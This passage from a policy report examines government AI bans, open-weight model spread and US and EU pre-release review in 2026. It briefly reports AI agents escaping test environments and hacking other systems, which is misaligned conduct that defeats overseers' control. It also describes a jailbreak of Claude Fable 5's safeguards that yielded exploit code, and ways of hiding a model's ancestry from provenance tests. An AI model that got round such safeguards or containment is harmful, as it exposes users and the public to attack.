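| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth's directive | Struck down in California |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Older military purchasing law | Struck down in California |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts | 2018 Act | Upheld in Washington |

In practice, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, but civilian agencies can buy Claude and contractors can use it for other customers. Interim rulings had produced a similar division by April, MeriTalk reported. This division may not last, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026: *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).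 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did agencies stop using the models?

The government-wide ban on Claude had been in place for less than a month when Lin first ruled against it on 26 March. In August, she found that agencies had followed the president's directive, but some of the agencies Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. Agencies therefore responded differently to the president's public order, even before the court ruled against it.

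The Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force throughout because the appeals court refused in April to pause it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of that order. The 180-day deadline for removal passed on 2 September. On 25 September, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the appeals court's decision let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. This suggests that removal was unfinished three weeks after the deadline, although a reporter's wording is weak evidence. Slow removal would not be surprising, because the Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms and its contractors supplied products that contained Claude or that they had built with its help.

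Here is how the three bans compare.

| Ban | When it applied | Remaining lawful use | Evidence that use stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, civilian agencies | From 24 July 2026 | Agencies with an approved exception | No figures before or after |
| Claude, all federal agencies | 27 February to 26 March 2026 | All civilian use, once the court had ruled | Agencies complied unevenly |
| Claude, Pentagon | From March 2026, with 180 days for removal | Contractors' work for other customers | Removal under way, probably unfinished in late September |

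Quick compliance doesn't necessarily mean that a ban has prevented much use, so the speed of removal has to be read alongside how much people used the model before. An agency with no DeepSeek products can comply with the order on the day it arrives, without anyone changing what they do. A military unit that has built Claude into its daily work may need months to comply, but the ban will have prevented far more use once the model is removed.

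Neither case gives that figure, and we don't know what people did next. Some of Claude's military users presumably switched to models on GenAI.mil, which would count as prevented use in the formula. Others may have used Claude on personal phones. Login counts for each model before and after March 2026 would show the switching but not the personal phone use.

The cases that become public are also unusual. The Anthropic dispute left hundreds of pages of court records because the company could afford to sue and had a large contract at stake. If an agency declines to approve a small company's chatbot, there may be no lawsuit or news story. These quiet refusals could easily affect what federal employees use more than the two famous bans do, but we can't count them from case reports.

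### Does public purchasing shape the wider market?

People often argue that governments can steer a market through what they buy. For AI models, this could happen if contractors dropped a banned model from all their work, if private buyers took the ban as a warning, or if developers changed their products for everyone to keep the government as a customer.

The case for the first is the strongest. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the appeals court's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Earlier, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised companies to look for Claude in their commercial operations as well as their federal work, and to plan for either dropping it or isolating it.

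A contractor's choice between dropping Claude and keeping it only for non-Pentagon work should depend on how much of its work is for the Pentagon. As an invented example, suppose that keeping two sets of AI tools apart costs $2 million a year, and that Claude is worth $1,000 a year for each employee who can use it. A contractor with 10,000 staff, 500 of them on Pentagon work, would lose $9.5 million a year by taking Claude away from the other 9,500, so it should pay for the separation. A contractor with 1,000 staff, 500 of them on Pentagon work, would lose only $500,000, so it should drop Claude. A ban could therefore spread through specialist defence companies and barely affect a large company with a small defence division.

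Unclear rules make a ban more likely to spread beyond the uses it covers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. A contractor that can't tell what the rules cover has a reason to avoid Claude even where it is allowed. But lawyers' advice and a trade group's warning only show what contractors might do, not how many dropped Claude.

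There is less evidence that private buyers treat a government ban as a warning. The DeepSeek order doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals. By February 2026, several governments had been restricting DeepSeek for a year. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models have handled more than 30% of US companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, every week since 8 February 2026. The share has been as high as 46%.

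That is a high share for products under official suspicion, but it is weak evidence against spillover. The share covers all Chinese models, not just DeepSeek's, and developers who choose OpenRouter are probably more willing than most companies to try a cheap foreign model. It might also have been higher without the restrictions. The evidence from South Korea is no clearer, because most of the fall in use of DeepSeek's app there probably came too early to have been caused by the February 2025 restrictions on government computers.

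Anthropic's sales to other customers are no easier to interpret. In April the appeals court described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to the company, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. But Lin found in an August order that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. The judges were partly assessing different things, since the actions before Lin included the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which could have cost the company far more than its Pentagon contract. Total revenue wouldn't show how much business the ban cost Anthropic either, because a fast-growing company can lose customers to a ban and still sell more than the year before.

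The government also sent private buyers mixed messages, so a bank deciding whether to buy Claude could have found official support for either choice. In early September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and a day later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lin noted that the government was meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

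Purchasing does seem to affect what developers offer the government itself. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use before the talks failed, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon.

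But these changes don't automatically reach other customers. Even before the dispute, Claude's terms for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial terms, and Claude Gov was a separate set of models. A developer that can sell the government a separate version doesn't have to change its main product. Government purchasing probably influences the wider market more when separate versions are expensive, as they might be for a small company with one product and few engineers.

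The contractor effect would be fairly easy to measure by comparing what defence contractors and similar firms with no federal work paid AI suppliers before and after March 2026. If contractors cut their spending on Claude by more than their Pentagon work could account for, the ban spread to their other work. The same comparison would miss most use of DeepSeek, because companies that run its free models on their own computers pay DeepSeek nothing.

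## Open-weight models: measurements of spread and the limits of lists

A company that runs a free DeepSeek model on its own computers may leave no invoice, login or web traffic for outsiders to see. The lists described so far depend heavily on such records. They also depend on someone being able to withdraw a system, but a developer can't take back copies of a model's weights after publishing them.

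### From release to product

Suppose the developer of a 30-billion-parameter model called Heron uploads its files to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A week later, a government adds Heron to a blocklist.

Hugging Face could find Heron by its name or by its *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Renaming the file doesn't change its hash. But within that week other people have *mirrored* Heron, or put copies on other websites, and each of those websites would have to check the list too.

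Somebody then compresses Heron by rounding its parameters. The model takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 15 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good laptop. The compressed version gives much the same answers, but its hash is different. Next, a small company trains Heron further on legal documents, renames it LexHelp and puts it inside an app for solicitors, who see only the app.

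| Step | Who could still enforce a list | What the entry would have to name |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The website with the original files | The model or its developer |
| Download at work | The employer, with a web filter | The website's address |
| Mirroring | Every website that holds a copy | The files' hashes |
| Compression | Websites that read the uploader's description | The model and all its compressed versions |
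| Further training | The same websites, if the uploader declares the original | The model and everything people derive from it |
| Renaming | Someone who tests the model itself | The model, with a test for its descendants |
| Use in an app | App stores and purchasing offices | The app, or a duty on its maker to declare the model |

An allowlist works better at the last steps, because it excludes LexHelp until somebody approves it. But the person who approves LexHelp may never learn that it contains Heron. The DeepSeek order's clause on other companies' products has the same weakness, because it works only if suppliers know what they used and admit it.

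### Which rules cover published weights

Because China's filing duty applies to services, a Chinese laboratory that uploads weights but runs no chatbot seems to have nothing to file. Most well-known developers run chatbots, so their names are on the list anyway. If a company adapts Heron for a public chatbot in China, officials can examine the model when the company files, but they have no such opportunity when a company in Brazil downloads the same weights.

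The Chinese government also encourages open release. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, says that local governments offer computing vouchers, tax concessions and cheaper data-centre access so that smaller companies can train or adapt open models. The authorities sometimes act against downloadable files, and in 2026 they had nine open-source datasets removed. Such a removal stops new downloads from one place but doesn't affect existing copies or models already trained on the data.

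On 4 August 2026, the White House showed companies a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It reportedly exempts open-weight models, but accounts differ on which ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who described an exemption for open models in general. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption only for the open models of US companies. Xinhua also reports the narrower exemption, and adds that other open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

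Outsiders can't settle the point from the text because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were also mostly absent from the preview, so the people the exemption concerns may know least about it.

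A good argument against exempting open models from review is that checking them before release matters more than it does for closed models. A developer can correct a fault in a closed model on its own servers after release, but nobody can correct every copy of an open one. The argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable, and that a voluntary American review has no power over developers in China. If only American developers had to wait, users could download a Chinese model in the meantime.

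Governments can test open models and warn people about them even when they have no power to stop their release. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

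The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open models. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These exemptions don't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must notify the European Commission of such models, and the Commission must publish a list of them.

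That list is closer to a registry of models than China's is, because a model can be on it even if no one has built a service with it. But it would rarely include descendants. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company behind LexHelp would use a tiny fraction of that.

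### How far open models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. A year earlier, the total for all three groups was 339 million, and American models were ahead.

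Hugging Face (2026) gives a lower Chinese share in its own spring report.

| What was counted | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, all kinds of model | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | Total by March 2026 | 56% |
| New models derived from those 1,500 | February 2026 | 70% |
| Text handled by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% |

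The shares differ partly because they are measured against different totals. The total behind the 41% includes image generators, other specialised models and many uploads by individuals with no clear country. The OpenRouter figure covers only the ten most used open models each month. It can't be compared with Chinese models' share of US companies' usage on OpenRouter, which has been 30% or more since February, because that usage includes closed models such as Claude.

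Alibaba's Qwen is the most common starting point for other people's models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 in August, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. By late November there were over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). At the August rate, a blocklist that named every Qwen derivative would be missing roughly 5,400 to 6,300 new ones after a month.

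Listing models by their developer's country wouldn't work well either. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a summary of Hugging Face's August report in 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. The organisations had trained the Chinese models further, compressed them or converted them to run on particular chips. A ban on models from Chinese companies would miss these adaptations unless it covered derivatives, in which case it would affect a large part of the American open-model industry.

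Open models are similarly popular on services that pass developers' requests to different companies' models. On one such service, Vercel, they handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. At about that time, the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese organisations, and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. As with OpenRouter's other figures, developers who are willing to switch models probably inflate these shares.

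### Why downloads are not use

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download. A software team whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month, perhaps without anybody reading an answer. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 20,000 employees would add one. The count excludes downloads from other websites, such as ModelScope.

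Download totals also depend heavily on the counting method. Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a busy month because Alibaba had just released a new version. At that rate, the six-month total would be about 920 million. Growth since February, other download sites and a wider range of models could account for some of the difference, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that use tripled. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reduces the counting problem by using Hugging Face's internal records with repeated downloads removed.

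Lambert and Brand acknowledge these faults but find that downloads follow the same trends as the available data on use. That seems right for the rise of Chinese models but less so for individual developers. Qwen leads in downloads, largely because of its small models, whereas DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter with 31% of the text in January 2026. DeepSeek's popular models are very large, and a company that hosts one for thousands of customers may need to download it only once.

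Derivatives are a better sign of interest because making one takes some work, although this is becoming less true. 凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new collections of files on Hugging Face in September 2026. The counts also differ, with Alibaba counting more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice as many as Hugging Face counted in the same month.

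The concentration of downloads on Hugging Face favours lists. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The site had 2.96 million public models at the time, so a list of about 44,000 would have covered almost all downloads, and officials could manage a list of that length. But downloads are this concentrated because hardly anyone has a reason to avoid the popular copies. If Hugging Face began removing them, people could upload the same models under new names within minutes, and downloads would spread across many more entries.

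### Tracing a model's ancestry

Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model they started from, and Lambert and Brand rely on this label to count derivatives. Uploaders who want credit or visitors will probably fill it in correctly, but someone trying to get round a blocklist would leave it blank.

Researchers have therefore looked for ancestry in the models themselves. If they have the files, they can compare parameters. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treated a model's parameters as one long vector and found that further training barely changed its direction. A descendant's vector therefore points in almost the same direction as its ancestor's, while an unrelated model's doesn't. Someone hiding a model's ancestry can defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the parameters in a way that changes the vector's direction but not the model's outputs. Zeng and colleagues countered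 this by calculating quantities that such rearrangements don't change.

App stores and purchasing offices usually see only a product's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to use such answers to test whether one model was derived from another. The method gives both models the same prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it identified as derived really were. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than in the models that governments worry about most.

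A larger share of the apps the method flags would be false positives if descendants were rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 legal apps in a store contain Heron, and a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 20 of the 29 flagged apps would not contain Heron. An app's maker can also change what the tester sees by adding hidden instructions, filtering the answers or switching between several models.

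Neither approach handles *distillation* well, where a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its parameters. The new model therefore has no inherited parameters to detect. The two models may answer alike, but so may two models that learned from the same public text. Ancestry tests are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious product than for screening every product in a store.

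### Hosts, clouds and hardware as gates

Defenders of lists can reply that most people will never download a model and will instead use an app or website, where some company runs the model on servers that a government can find. A developer may have lost control of its weights, but many of the companies hosting them are the kind of local intermediary that gatekeeper theory relies on.

This reply is strongest for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, more than 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the previous version, Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

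Among downloads of models whose size is known, 83% were for models with under a billion parameters and only 1% were for models with over 100 billion. Yet very large open models handle much of the traffic on OpenRouter. People seem to run small models themselves and rent access to large ones, though many of the small-model downloads are for specialised programs that sort text or search documents, not chatbots.

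Hosts could therefore enforce a list against the most capable open models, but there could be many hosts. When Italy objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could cut off the whole country by itself. But once Moonshot releases a model's weights, any company with enough chips can offer the model in any country. A government would have to persuade every host its citizens can reach, or at least all the cheap and convenient ones. Suppose 70% of the attempted use of a banned open model goes through hosts, and they all refuse it. If half of that refused use moves to foreign hosts or to copies people run themselves, the list prevents 35% of the attempted use.

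A hosting company that sells answers from Kimi K3 knows which model it is running, but one that rents out empty servers doesn't, because the customer loads the files. To enforce a list, the server company would have to inspect customers' files or require customers to declare what they run. Either would intrude on customers much more than refusing to offer a named model.

The server business is concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly 63% of the world's cloud market at the end of 2024, according to Jernite and colleagues. Hugging Face is a host as well as a library, and half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use it to run their own or open models, 龙 reports. A rule that bound these four companies would cover a lot of business use, but the DeepSeek order doesn't require them to refuse private customers.

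Controlling the supply of advanced chips is a less selective measure than listing approved models. It can limit how many people run very large models, but the same chips can run both listed and unlisted ones. Rai notes that American export controls also haven't stopped Chinese developers from competing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has announced a trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic chips.

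There is no comparable count of the models people run on their own machines, because a disconnected laptop sends no records. Running models locally is likely to become more common as better compression reduces the memory they need. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, would fit in about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and in its first month it set a Hugging Face record for how quickly a model gained likes. Even if hosts enforced a list perfectly, it would not affect a copy of Qwen running on a student's laptop.

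### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what the open models can do. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face's November report put the lag at two to five months on a different ranking.

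The performance gap between open and closed models varies a lot by task. In DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, while Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41. On a test of scientific work, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open models less than 10%. For this reason, Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to summing up the gap in one number.

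A single ranking can also change quickly. In late October, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime.

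For government review, the most relevant gap is in hacking. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in August that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (Semafor, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months.

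These figures suggest how long a list that covers only closed models can keep a dangerous capability away from the public. If officials stop a company from releasing a model with a new hacking ability in January, an open model with a similar ability may be available by July or August. Users could also remove the open model's safeguards, which they can't do with a closed model running on its developer's servers.

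## Frontier models: the record of government review before release

A few companies decide when the public gets a dangerous new capability, until an open model catches up. In 2026 the US government began reviewing some of these companies' models before release, mainly because it feared what hackers could do with them. Governments also worry about models that could help someone build a weapon and models that their developers might lose control of.

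### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could already test such models. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give its parent agency, NIST, access to their major models. In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

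President Trump was hours from signing an order on testing when he postponed it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". That draft would have set up a 90-day testing regime, CyberScoop (2026) reported, and Trump worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, allows for 30 days at most. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary procedure:

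1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold and decides which models pass it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
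4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

Outsiders can't check which models belong on this list, because they don't know the tests or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the tests independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

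The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to make a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

### How Fable 5 came off the market and went back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. It also gave a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

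Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

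The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, taking Fable offline did not keep this ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the problem minor, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

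Anthropic then trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, which makes it hard to say how much the new classifier improved security.

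The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch but reversed course within days. Officials had not determined from their early access whether the model was safe enough to sell.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 partners

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

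OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. This was an allowlist of customers rather than models, but it can have the same effect on everyone left off it. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it shared the partners' participation with the government. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that officials approved each company individually. If Stan is right, officials had much more control, because they could have kept a company off the list.

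OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which the company's safety policy requires the strictest precautions. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software that Chrome is built on, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

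On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the government's "green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The same article quotes the White House denying that any such approval existed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the preview began. It released its next flagship on 3 September, 69 days after the preview began, so access was restricted for nearly a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as the company's leading model.

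### An unpublished framework, and GPT-6 Astra

In early August, the administration finished the framework that the order had called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It showed the text to a few companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a company that took part could also share its models with foreign governments.

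People who attended the August meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It requires secure storage for models under review and detailed logs of who opens them. It exempts open-weight models, at least American ones.

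This secrecy could reduce coverage. Companies the White House did not brief may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

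Developers seem to have cooperated so far. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI's tests suggested it might reach the Critical level. OpenAI slowed the model's development and release in August, as its own safety policy required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration.

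Astra did reach that level. OpenAI released it on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then more widely, but kept its most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's review a "productive process" in an interview covered in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

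| Model | What the government did | Effect on release | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Imposed export controls after launch | Offline for almost three weeks | New classifier, with more false alarms |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit access, then tested the model | Public launch 13 days after the preview began | None known |
| Google 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had early access | None known | None known |
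| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before release | OpenAI slowed it under its own policy | OpenAI added safeguards under its own policy |

Officials refused none of the four models outright, and the one clear change to a product was to exactly what they had complained about. The theory of registration by delay predicted this, although four models are a very small test. Astra is hard to count either way. OpenAI's policy dates from 2023, so the company might have done the same without government review, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose its best model for almost three weeks.

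### Voluntary review or de facto licence?

Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, though not in law. No single step created a licence, he writes, but the government now decides what standards the top models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. After the export controls on Anthropic, no developer could treat a request from Washington as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

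The White House denies that companies need government permission to release a model. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about a release's timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His wording suggests that the release did need approval.

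The official also relied on the order's licensing clause, which says only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use powers they have under other laws, and another section expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. That would protect developers from a scheme based on the order alone, but it would help less against export controls, which have their own legal basis. Anthropic complied at once and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, so there was little left for a court to decide.

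The voluntary procedure isn't a licence in the strict sense, because OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request about GPT-5.6. But Anthropic could not lawfully have kept selling Fable to foreigners after 12 June, so officials had a way to take a model off the market, and everyone who received their requests knew that.

OpenAI's explanation fits this reading. The company said it disliked the limited preview and didn't want such a process to become the default, but thought going along with it was the surest path to a wide release. It would be odd to say this if the decision were entirely the company's. However, Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer.

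Conner is right about the government's power, though the official is also right about the text of the order. "De facto licensing" describes June and July well, but it may be too strong for September, when the most dangerous of the four models went through review with no public sign of a dispute.

Officials might also use such a power badly. Conner imagines a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other. Nobody has reported such a case, but under an unpublished framework, one could happen without outsiders finding out. Although Anthropic lost Fable for weeks, it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The order may have made such a law easier to write. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business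 and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities, and that the order creates one.

### What the EU can do

The European Union's powers are already in statute and centre on the AI Act's list of models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the list's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification can therefore come before the model is finished, much earlier than the US review.

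A model's place on this list creates duties for its developer but neither permits nor forbids its release. The developer must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. These cover a much wider range than the hacking tests in the American order.

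Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict sales of the model in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can release a model without prior approval, so this isn't a licence either. It is a power to intervene after release, like the one the Commerce Department used on Fable, but the grounds and penalties are public and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

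The Commission seems to have used little of this so far. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. No fine or sales restriction had become public by then. The threat of a €600 million fine may still change how a developer behaves, but it would be hard to tell whether the developer acted because of that threat, to satisfy Washington, or for its own reasons.

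### How a dangerous model can pass

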